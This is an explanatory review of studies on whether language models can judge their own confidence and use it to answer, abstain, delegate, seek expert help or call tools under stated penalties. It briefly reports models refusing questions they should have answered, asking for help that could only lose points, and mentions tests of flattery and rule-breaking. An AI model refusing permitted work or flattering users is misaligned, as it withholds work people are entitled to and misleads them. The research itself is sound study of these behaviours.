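Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025 without asking them for their confidence. Each model first took a baseline test of science and general-knowledge questions, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. In the Delegate Game, the model then saw a record of 50 other questions, including which ones a simulated teammate had got right. For each new question, the model could answer or pass it to the teammate, and its goal was to maximize the team's right answers.

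A model that can judge its own chances should pass on the questions it got wrong at baseline. But a model could also do fairly well by passing on questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty. These included the subject, the length of the question, the share of characters that weren't letters and, for the science questions, a human difficulty rating. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman added the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

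A partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that such signs explain. If *x* is the choice to answer, *y* is being right at baseline and *z* is how easy the question looks, then

*r*(*xy*·*z*) = [*r*(*xy*) − *r*(*xz*) × *r*(*yz*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*xz*)²) × (1 − *r*(*yz*)²)]

Suppose a model's choice to answer correlates at 0.30 with being right and at 0.50 with the question looking easy, and being right correlates at 0.40 with the question looking easy. The partial correlation between answering and being right, controlling for how easy the question looks, is 0.10 / 0.79 = 0.13, so more than half of the original relationship came from how easy the questions looked.

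Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation between baseline correctness and the choice to answer was 0.3, and few models showed a significant partial correlation on all four sets. Correctness is a harsh standard here, because even the models' token probabilities separated right from wrong baseline answers only moderately well at best, with AUROCs of 0.5 to 0.75. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of the baseline token probabilities, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

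The visible features of a question often influenced the choice to pass as much or more, and models misused them. Nearly 30% of the features that made models pass more often were associated with higher baseline accuracy. For example, several models chose to pass more often on factual questions with numerical answers, even though they had done better than average on those.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the option well enough to beat both its own accuracy and its teammate's, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer factual ones.

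A model might choose to answer rather than pass just because it has a strong candidate answer, without assessing its confidence. Ackerman ran a version of the experiment in which selected models first chose only whether to answer or pass. The effect shrank but generally remained. However, only experiments that change the confidence itself can show that confidence drives the choice.

Newer and more capable models generally had higher partial correlations. The trend was statistically significant on three of the four question sets and just short of significance on multiple-choice factual questions. But two of the newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did poorly. GPT-5 rarely passed questions, even to a good teammate, which may have hidden any ability it had to predict whether it would answer correctly. Part of the trend came from weaker models changing their answers more often between the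 baseline test and the game.

It's unclear whether the trend has continued since August 2025. Blandfort and Pawar tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no clear sign that they predicted their own behaviour better than smaller models did. The confidence interval was too wide to rule out a modest improvement, and most of the tests concerned behaviour such as flattery and rule-breaking rather than accuracy.

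### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the baseline test again. The prompt doesn't show the model its earlier answer, but says, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that the model must choose a different one. To follow the instruction reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said, and knowing that the question is hard doesn't help it do that.

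Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording of a prompt changes. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version, which said that the earlier response had been lost in transmission. The score is

(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 52% in the game scores 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.4. A perfect score is 1, and the best models reached only about 0.5.

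A model could raise its score without predicting its earlier answer, for example by choosing at random, picking implausible options, or behaving more erratically. Ackerman checked for each of these in the models that provide token probabilities. Random choice would give chance accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but the models with raised scores did better than chance. A model choosing implausible options would rarely pick its original second choice. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, found that GPT-4o picked its second choice in 44% of its changed answers on science questions and 73% on factual ones, where chance would give 33%.

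Erratic behaviour was harder to rule out, because several models had more scattered token probabilities in the game than at baseline. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both question sets. They weren't especially good at the Delegate Game, which suggests that the two games measure different abilities.

Models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. This counts against the simple interpretation that a model most easily predicts the answers it was surest of, and so should change those most reliably. The models may have tended to keep a confident answer even when they could identify it.

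### How far the two studies conflict

Moran and Whiting report finding no significant model-specific self-knowledge in what models say, while Ackerman concludes that models have a limited ability to assess their own confidence, and both conclusions could be right.

Ackerman controls for how hard a question looks and how hard it is for people, but not for how hard it is for other language models. A model that can identify what is difficult for language models in general would do well in the Delegate Game and still fail Moran and Whiting's test. Bao and colleagues found only modest correlations between human and machine difficulty, so controlling for human difficulty could leave much of machine difficulty uncontrolled.

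How confidence is measured also matters. Ackerman asked models to state their confidence directly and compared these statements with the models' choices in the Delegate Game. Stated confidence depended more than the choices did on visible signs of difficulty and, in most cases, less on the entropy of the model's own answers. Moran and Whiting measured stated confidence, which shared cues influence more, so their result may not apply to what models do.

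Success in the Second Chance Game is harder to explain by shared difficulty, but models often choose the same wrong answer. A model could therefore raise its score by avoiding the answer most models would give, without using any information specific to itself.

A fairly easy analysis could settle much of this. Ackerman's models took the same kinds of baseline test, so a researcher could add the other models' results on each question to the controls. If the partial correlations stayed near 0.3, the models would have information about themselves that other models' results don't provide. The correlations would probably shrink a good deal, given how well models predict one another, but perhaps not to zero on factual questions.

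### When a sense of difficulty is enough

Model E's confidence reflects only difficulty, but it is good enough for choosing which answers to withhold. The model gets 65% of its questions right. If it withholds its answers to the hard questions, 90% of the remaining answers are right. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, its score per 100 questions rises from 30 to 40.

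A predictor trained on several models' results can outperform a model's own confidence. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models. With an error limit of 5%, the predictor's confidence allowed 30% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own token probabilities. The predictor had access to each answer as well as the question, so its confidence reflected more than the question's difficulty. It worked less well on new sets of questions.

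Difficulty is much less useful for deciding which model should answer. If Model E's 50 hard questions are sent to Model F, on average F corrects 12 of E's errors and misses 12 questions that E would have got right. Choosing between two equally good models requires knowing which questions each is good at, and Model E's confidence doesn't provide that information.

Handing questions to a stronger model can work, but the hardest questions aren't necessarily the best ones to send. Bao and colleagues sorted questions into four groups by difficulty and compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two weaker models. GPT-5.4 scored 33 percentage points higher on the hardest group, 46 points higher on the next hardest, and slightly below the average on the easiest. The two hardest groups had only about 35 questions each, so the difference between 33 and 46 points could be due to chance.

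One rule sent a question to GPT-5.5 only if a weaker model gave moderately consistent answers to reworded versions of it. Compared with the best alternative rule, this improved accuracy by 4.4 points in one of four tests and by less than one point in the other three.

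## Whether decisions change with the cost of a mistake

The worse the consequences of a mistake, the more confident a model should be before it answers. In a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making, but a wrong drug dose can kill someone. A model that uses its confidence well should therefore abstain more often as the consequences get worse. Researchers can test this by stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and then raising it.

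### How confident is confident enough

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and abstaining scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth, on average,

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

The expected score for answering is at least zero when *p* ≥ *L*/(1 + *L*), so that fraction is the decision threshold. It is 50% when *L* = 1, 80% when *L* = 4 and 99% when *L* = 99. If a model is 98% sure of an answer, its expected score for giving that answer is 0.90 points when *L* = 4 and −1 point when *L* = 99.

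Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, restate the rule as credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for wrong answers. If wrong answers score 0 and abstaining earns *L*/(1 + *L*) points, the threshold is unchanged. A penalty of 3 points is therefore equivalent to 75% credit for abstaining, which they consider easier to understand.

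### Regret and the decision value of confidence

Regret is the score lost by a choice compared with the best choice available on the stated probabilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive a simple formula for it. If the model states confidence *c* and the threshold is *τ*, then a choice on the wrong side of the threshold has

regret = (1 + *L*) × |*c* − *τ*|

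and a choice on the right side has none. For example, a model that answers at 70% confidence when *L* is 4 has a regret of 5 × |0.7 − 0.8| = 0.5 points.

Regret measures whether a model's choices fit its stated confidence, not whether they score well. A model that answers every question with a stated confidence of 100% has zero regret, whatever the penalty for mistakes and however often it is wrong.

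The decision value of confidence measures results instead. It is the score from using the model's confidence on each question, minus the score of the best policy that ignores confidence. Without confidence, there is no basis for treating questions differently, so the best policy is either to answer them all or to abstain on them all. The table shows the calculation for Model E, which stated 90% confidence on 50 easy questions and got 45 right, and stated 40% on 50 hard ones and got 20 right.

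| Penalty *L* | Threshold | Always answer | Always abstain | Use confidence | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 61.5 | 0 | 61.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 80% | −75 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 99 | 99% | −3,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model E's confidence is useful here only when the threshold falls between 40% and 90%, so that the model answers some questions and abstains on others. At a penalty of 99, it abstains on every question, which anyone could do without knowing its confidence. Comparing it only with always answering would still credit its confidence with 3,400 points. At a penalty of 0.1, it answers every question, and comparing it only with always abstaining would wrongly credit its confidence with 61.5 points.

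The decision value can also be negative. If Model E stated 95% confidence on its hard questions, it would answer every question at a penalty of 4 and score 75 points less than if it had answered none.

### Ten models under rising penalties

Wang and colleagues' test, RiskEval, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. They ran it in January 2026 on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its reasoning mode. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard, expert-written), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In the prompt, they stated the scoring rule, allowed the model to reply "ABSTAIN", and asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence.

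The models almost never abstained, and raising the penalty barely changed that. Their stated confidence stayed the same, as it should have, because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. Up to a penalty of 5, most choices agreed with the threshold rule, largely because the models' stated confidence was high enough to justify answering. At penalties of 10 or more, agreement fell sharply on the two harder sets.

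The prompt's request for a "best answer" may have led the models to answer when they would otherwise have abstained. A second version of the prompt included instructions to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the second version still contained the request for a best answer.

Wang and colleagues then had a program apply the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence and withhold every answer that fell below the threshold. The table shows the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + *L*, which keeps the largest penalties from dominating the average.

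| Model | Average stated confidence | Model's own choices | Outside rule | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | −0.795 | −0.115 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.842 | −0.185 | 0 |
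| Gemma 3n | 88% | −0.862 | −0.295 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 | 0 |

The outside rule improved every model's score by at least 0.3, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful confidence signals they fail to use. But even with the rule, all ten models scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question, so the decision value of their stated confidence was negative. The rule helped because it made the models abstain more.

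Under the outside rule, the score equals the share of answers the rule kept times the difference between their accuracy and the threshold, so a negative score means that those answers were right less often than the threshold requires. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of −0.462 is possible only if, on average, no more than about 53% of its kept answers were right, although the model had given each of them at least 91% confidence. GPT-5-nano did best mainly because its stated confidence was so low that the rule could withhold nearly all its answers.

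These results also show that regret can be misleading. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models because it was nearly always confident and nearly always answered. GPT-5-nano had the highest regret, but its own choices scored better than Qwen3-Next's.

Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence still ranked its answers usefully. The model got roughly 39% of the questions right, judging by its average confidence and calibration error, while the accuracy of its most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off, was 53%. But its confidence numbers were far too high to compare with a threshold of 91% or more. Humanity's Last Exam is also an especially harsh test of stated confidence, because its makers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer.

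On GPQA Diamond, the outside rule brought scores at high penalties close to zero, with a best result of 0.007. This is partly because even a perfect set of answers can't score above 0.091 once the penalty reaches 10. On GSM8K, nine of the ten models scored above zero with the rule, but the same nine also did so without it because they got nearly all the questions right. The rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score there because the model was underconfident, so the rule withheld many right answers.

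### Models that can do the sum but don't

Even older models could do the simple arithmetic that the threshold rule requires. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on multiple-choice questions with stated payoffs. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When they were instead given a pure gamble on four boxes with the same payoffs, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

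Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble combining three skills: answering the question, estimating their confidence, and weighing the payoffs. Giving each skill its own prompt and passing the result to the next often helped a great deal when mistakes were heavily penalized. Putting the same three steps into a single prompt gave no consistent improvement.

This time some of the gain remains after comparison with refusing every question, which scores zero. On medical exam questions with a penalty of 8, GPT-4o scored 0.15 points per question when it had no option to refuse and 0.48 with separate prompts, so its confidence had a decision value of about 0.33. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was about 0.27. The other four models scored below zero on the same questions, and all six scored below zero on GPQA at penalties of both 4 and 8.

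Separate prompts also did not fix excess caution. When a right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, answering was worthwhile if the chance of being right was above 20%, and a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The models should therefore have answered every question, but they refused some and scored slightly worse than when they couldn't refuse. In a smaller test on GPQA, two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate prompts, but their scores stayed below zero.

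### Paying a dollar for failure

By contrast, Barkan, Black and Sourbut reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025) that all the models they tested made roughly rational decisions, but that these turned out badly because the models overestimated their chances of success.

Their first experiment measured those estimates without asking the models to make a decision. Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, after being warned that failure would be "a very costly mistake". The researchers turned off reasoning where they could, to stop the models from solving the task first. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most had an AUROC above chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

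In the second experiment, the model played a contractor who received nine offers in a row. Each contract paid $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it failed. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether it had worked. Earlier contracts and results stayed in its context. The system prompt instructed the model to decline any contract it wasn't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

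Exactly half of the contracts were solvable, so accepting them all or declining them all would each give an expected profit of zero. Profit in this experiment therefore equals the decision value of the model's choices. Perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted most contracts at first but about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 received the same kind of feedback but hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most from failure, although their AUROC improved only slightly.

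A model can earn more without getting better at telling easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose it accepts 98% of the solvable contracts and 84% of the unsolvable ones, for an average profit of 7 cents. If it becomes stricter and accepts 69% of the solvable contracts and 31% of the unsolvable ones, its average profit rises to 19 cents, even if its AUROC stays at 0.76. Declining contracts at random would have earned nothing extra, so models that profited from caution must already have had some ability to tell which tasks were hard.

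Barkan and colleagues made half the contracts solvable for every model by using tasks that all their models had solved and tasks that all had failed. (They adjusted the selection slightly for two models released later.) A model could therefore have made perfect choices by knowing what is hard for language models in general, without knowing anything specific to its own abilities.

### How rational the contractors were

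Barkan and colleagues based their claim of rationality on two checks. They first looked for a confidence threshold that separated accepted contracts from declined ones, allowing the threshold to vary with earnings so far. These thresholds predicted nearly all decisions. They then calculated how much each model would have to value money for its thresholds to make sense, and found that every model behaved as if it preferred more money to less and disliked risk.

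This standard is weaker than it sounds, because the first check allows any threshold that fits the model's own choices. A model that accepts almost everything therefore passes almost automatically, even though the prompt's instruction to maximise expected profit implies accepting only at 50% confidence or more. The model also wrote its confidence and its decision on the same line, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent. The experiment shows that the models' decisions were consistent with their stated confidence, but because failure always cost $1, it can't show whether they would have required more confidence if failure had cost $10.

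The third experiment tracked confidence during 499 longer programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success after each one. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude's estimates usually fell instead, but they came from agents other than the one doing the work.

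The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below where it had started. They quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, then slowly became confident on tasks they failed too. Anyone using this confidence to stop doomed attempts would have done better to check it early. The four reasoning models in the experiment were no better than the others at predicting their own success. However, the estimates had no consequences in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether any model would have given up to avoid a loss.

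### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once the penalties are lined up. The table compares RiskEval with Barkan and colleagues' contracts.

| | RiskEval | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | 0.1 to 100 points | $1 |
| Threshold | 9% to 99% | 50% |
| Wording | Give your best answer | Decline if not confident |
| When the model decides | While answering | Before writing the code |
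| Feedback | None | Result and running total |

RiskEval's models also mostly chose in line with their stated confidence when the penalty was low. At a penalty of 1, a model that says it is 85% sure should answer, so a test at that penalty can't distinguish a model that weighs costs from an overconfident model that always answers. Always answering looks rational in the contract experiment but reckless in RiskEval when the penalty is 100.

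This doesn't explain why some contractors became more cautious. Feedback and the warnings about overconfidence probably helped, since the Sonnet models accepted fewer contracts as failures accumulated. But they weren't enough on their own, because GPT-4.1 received both and barely changed. The choice of models also matters, and RiskEval included no Claude models. Deciding before doing the work may also help, since Wu and colleagues found that models weighed payoffs better when the decision had its own prompt. Nobody has separated these explanations, but it would be easy to run the contract experiment with failures costing $1, $4 and $99, with and without feedback.

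### Stronger models respond, but not enough

Some newer results show models adjusting to costs. Servajean and Servajean told GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium that one of the two possible answers to a question carried a high risk if it was wrong. The models couldn't abstain, but they could demand more evidence before giving the risky answer. Signal detection theory measures this with the criterion

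*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

which is zero when the model favours neither answer. With a *d*′ of 2, moving the criterion from 0 to 0.6 would cut false alarms from 16% to about 5%, and reduce hits from 84% to about 66%.

GPT-5's criterion moved further than in this example, to above 0.6 or below −0.6 depending on which answer was risky. The other two models' criteria usually moved in the right direction, but less consistently. In most comparisons *d*′ didn't change much, which suggests the models mainly changed their answers on sentences they found hard to classify. Avoiding the risky answer at random would have lowered *d*′. The risk was described in words, without point values, so there is no best criterion to compare theirs with.

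Kalai and colleagues tested how four stronger models respond to stated payoffs, using 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA. They gave the threshold directly in the prompt, instructing the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 50%, 75% or 90%. Unlike the models in RiskEval, all four abstained more as the threshold rose. The table shows points per question at a penalty of 1. The "always answer" column is calculated from each model's accuracy when instructed never to abstain.

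| Model | Always answer | Always abstain | Model's own choices | Gain over the better fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.42 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

All four models gained from choosing which questions to answer. Although they had become more cautious at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero and would have done better to abstain on everything.

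The strength of the model probably matters more than the clearer wording, which spared the models from having to calculate a threshold. In the newest study, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave the same wording to 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered their abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. Depending on the model, choices on up to 40% of the questions were inconsistent across thresholds, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. In a small side test, Kalai and colleagues stated penalties instead of thresholds and got results similar to their threshold results. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also found that large models followed instructed thresholds only partly.

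Adding one line to Moon's prompt changed abstention much more than the threshold did. The line told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and at a threshold of 75% it raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Someone who tested the models at only one threshold could have mistaken them for careful ones. AA-Omniscience has the same problem because it uses only one penalty, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would abstain more if the penalty for mistakes were larger.

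### Correcting the numbers before using them

RiskEval's outside rule failed on Humanity's Last Exam because it used the models' stated confidence without correcting it. Moon tried an outside rule that corrected its confidence signal, P(True), which is the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. Moon used marked answers to work out how often answers at each level of P(True) were correct, and the rule compared that rate with the threshold.

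At a threshold of 75% (a penalty of 3), the uncorrected P(True) lost about 0.40 points per question, while the corrected version gained 0.05 on a sample of the same questions. The corrected version gained 0.18 at a penalty of 1 and 0.01 at a penalty of 9, so its advantage over answering nothing almost disappeared as the penalty rose. A method that perfectly identified the correct answers would have gained about 0.47 at every penalty, because it would have given only those answers.

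The correction also depends on having graded answers to similar questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the rule selected 29% of the questions to answer at the 75% threshold, and the score was again below zero.

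## Whether uncertainty leads a model to seek information it needs

A model that is uncertain about its answer can get help instead of immediately giving or withholding the answer. It can run a search, use a calculator, consult an expert or request clarification from the user. All of these take time or money, so the model has to estimate both how likely it is to be wrong and how much the help would improve its chances of answering correctly.

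### What help is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. A model can answer by itself, with a chance *p* of being right, or give up 0.1 points to use the answer of an expert who is right 80% of the time. Using the expert's answer earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points on average, while the model's own answer earns *p*. Asking the expert is therefore better only when *p* is below 70%. It raises the average score by 0.2 points when *p* is 50% and lowers it by 0.2 when *p* is 90%.

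For an expert with accuracy *a* and a cost of *k*, asking changes the expected score by

*a* − *k* − *p*

so low confidence isn't a sufficient reason to seek help. A model that is 30% sure of a figure nobody has published gains nothing by searching for it. Training methods often blur this point. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Decision*, a survey of how researchers train models to look things up, distinguish recognising uncertainty, deciding to search, and estimating whether a search is worth its cost. They list predicting a search's usefulness in advance as an open challenge.

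Knowing *p* for each question helps only if the best choice varies from question to question. Model E, from the earlier examples, gets 90% of its 50 easy questions right and 40% of its 50 hard ones. It scores 65 points if it always answers and 70 if it always asks the expert. If it asks only on the hard questions, it scores 45 + 35 = 80, so the decision value of its confidence is 10 points. If the deduction for asking were 0.5 points instead, asking would be worth 0.3 points, less than the 0.4 points Model E would average by answering even the hard questions itself. It should then never ask, and its confidence would add nothing.

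### Missing facts and unclear requests

The right kind of help depends on what the model is uncertain about. If someone asks for the melting point of tungsten, the model can find the answer by searching, but not by asking the user. An agent told to buy a blue shirt, with no size mentioned, needs to ask the user because searching the shop won't reveal the size they want.

A single confidence number does not show this difference. An agent that states 40% confidence may doubt that it can find the right shirt, or it may not know which shirt the user wants. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, and there is much more evidence on missing facts.

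### Paying for help that can only lose points

In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, Jiahao You and colleagues offered expert help to seven open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. The models answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy and score penalty. The expert was right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time. Consulting it meant a fixed deduction of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, plus one of six deductions for waiting, which ranged from 0 to 1.5 points. The prompt included the expert's accuracy and both deductions, and the model replied with a digit from 1 to 4 to choose an answer or 5 to consult the expert.

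The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities in a separate prompt that didn't mention an expert. They corrected it using 1,000 other questions, which left it well calibrated.

When the penalty for waiting is 1.5 points, asking the expert scores at most −0.5, even if the expert is right, while a wrong answer from the model scores 0. Asking is therefore a mistake no matter how unsure the model is, yet the models asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of these trials. The scoring rule alone shows that these requests were mistakes, so the result would hold even if the confidence measurements were wrong.

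The models asked for information more often when they were less confident, which meets the control test because their behaviour changed with their uncertainty. When waiting carried no penalty, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% of those in their most confident tenth.

The models hardly adapted their requests for help to the expert's accuracy or the penalty for waiting. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4 to +6. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for waiting should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 points, but four of the seven models asked 12 to 14 points more often.

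One possible explanation is that any extra text about the expert makes asking more likely. In five models, adding that the expert replies after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, raised asking by 0.7 to 23 points.

Poor arithmetic is another part of the problem. Jiahao You and colleagues also gave the models only their chance of being right, the expert's accuracy and the cost, without a question. The models chose the better option 59% to 69% of the time, on a test where always making the same choice would score 50%. When the prompt gave the two expected scores already worked out, they chose correctly 83% to 99.7% of the time. But when three models answered science questions, adding a table of expected scores to the prompt lowered the accuracy of their own answers by 6 to 36 points.

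These are small models, and the researchers had switched off their reasoning modes. The failure was common but not universal in a broader run of 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The expert in that run was right 80% of the time. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of the models clearly asked more than 5% of the time, and 16 of those asked more than half the time. The results for the other 18 were compatible with a rate of 5% or less.

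### What fine-tuning changes

The researchers then fine-tuned three of the models on the same kind of offer, using three training methods. On new questions with costs in the training range, regret (calculated from the models' corrected confidence) fell by 59–87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

The models also became less consistent after training. An expert who is right 90% of the time, at a deduction of 0.2 points, is worth exactly as much as one who is right 80% of the time, at a deduction of 0.1, so a model should treat the two offers alike. The researchers presented equivalent offers in groups of three. The models' decisions differed within 5% to 10% of the groups before training and within 11% to 31% afterwards.

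A model that ignores the terms of an offer is perfectly consistent. The experiment included a version of Qwen3-4B trained on shuffled offers, so the terms in the prompt no longer matched the choice that training rewarded. Its decisions differed within fewer than 1% of the groups, yet its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% when the same method used the correct terms. Much of the improvement therefore didn't require the model to use the stated accuracy and cost, and may have come from asking at a more sensible overall rate.

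When the penalty for waiting was 0.4 to 0.7 points, higher than in training, two of the models still improved, but SmolLM3-3B's regret rose by 0.03 to 0.10 points per question.

### When average accuracy is enough

A program outside the model can also decide when to ask an expert. Jiahao You and colleagues tested this with eight small models and 2,000 trivia questions. The expert was a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which was correct about 64% of the time. The program compared each small model's corrected stated confidence with the value of asking, then used either the model's stored answer or the expert's. It earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models did when they decided for themselves whether to ask.

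The control experiment showed that the program did not need the models' confidence in each answer to achieve that result. The researchers replaced this confidence with a single number per model, its average accuracy on other questions. The program then made the same choice for every question under a given set of costs, and it still gained 0.185 to 0.276 points. Compared with this simpler rule, using the confidence in each answer changed the score by between −0.011 and 0.000 points, so the decision value of the confidence was zero or slightly negative.

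The scoring explains some of this. The experiment averaged over 18 conditions, and in 7 of them one choice was better whatever the model's confidence. For example, a model should never ask when asking loses it 0.8 points and the expert is right 64% of the time. The stated confidence was also sometimes poor. After correction, Gemma-4-E4B's was the same for every question, so it couldn't be used to separate questions that needed help from those that didn't.

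Another reason may be that the expert finds the same questions hard. The program assumed the expert had a 64% chance of being right on every question. Suppose the 80% expert in the Model E example is right on 98% of the easy questions and 62% of the hard ones. After the 0.1-point penalty, asking is worth 0.88 points on an easy question and 0.52 on a hard one. Model E's best policy is still to ask only about the hard questions, but it now scores 45 + 26 = 71 points, against 70 for always asking. The decision value of its confidence has dropped from 10 points to 1, although its confidence is as good as before.

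Confidence could still help with these decisions if the signal were better or if the expert's strengths differed from the model's. But anyone who reports a gain from routing questions by confidence should compare it with routing by average accuracy, which may account for most or all of the gain.

### Who needs a tool

For tools such as calculators and search engines, researchers distinguish overuse, which is calling a tool the model doesn't need, from underuse, which is failing to call one it does need. Measuring either requires defining when a model needs a tool.

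The simplest approach is to label each task by whether it needs tools and use the same label for every model. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, labelled tools by criteria such as whether they provide live data, private data or heavy computation, and built 1,076 tasks from them. They asked 18 models which tools each task required, then separately had the models attempt the tasks. Of the tasks that required no tools, GPT-5.5 correctly identified 68% but attempted only 33% without tools. GPT-4o identified only 24% but attempted 46% without tools. A model can therefore use tools on tasks it says don't need them, or not use them on tasks it says do.

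A single label can't be right for every model, though, because one model may reliably do a multiplication that another gets wrong. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four open models attempt every question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a model on a question if that model failed it at least once. Then they offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions.

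The models called the tool when it wasn't needed (overuse) or didn't call it when it was (underuse) on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The table lists the two errors separately. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often either error would have occurred if the model had followed the better of two fixed rules, always calling the tool or never calling it.

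| Model | Questions | Tool needed | Overuse | Underuse | Total mismatch | Better fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 14.5% | 38.2% | 3.5% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 20.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 40.6% | 8.4% | 30.1% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 52.1% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 54.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual | 26.3% | 13.2% | 17.9% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
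| Qwen3-4B | Factual | 31.3% | 23.1% | 18.7% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 27.9% | 14.9% | 15.9% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Factual | 27.2% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

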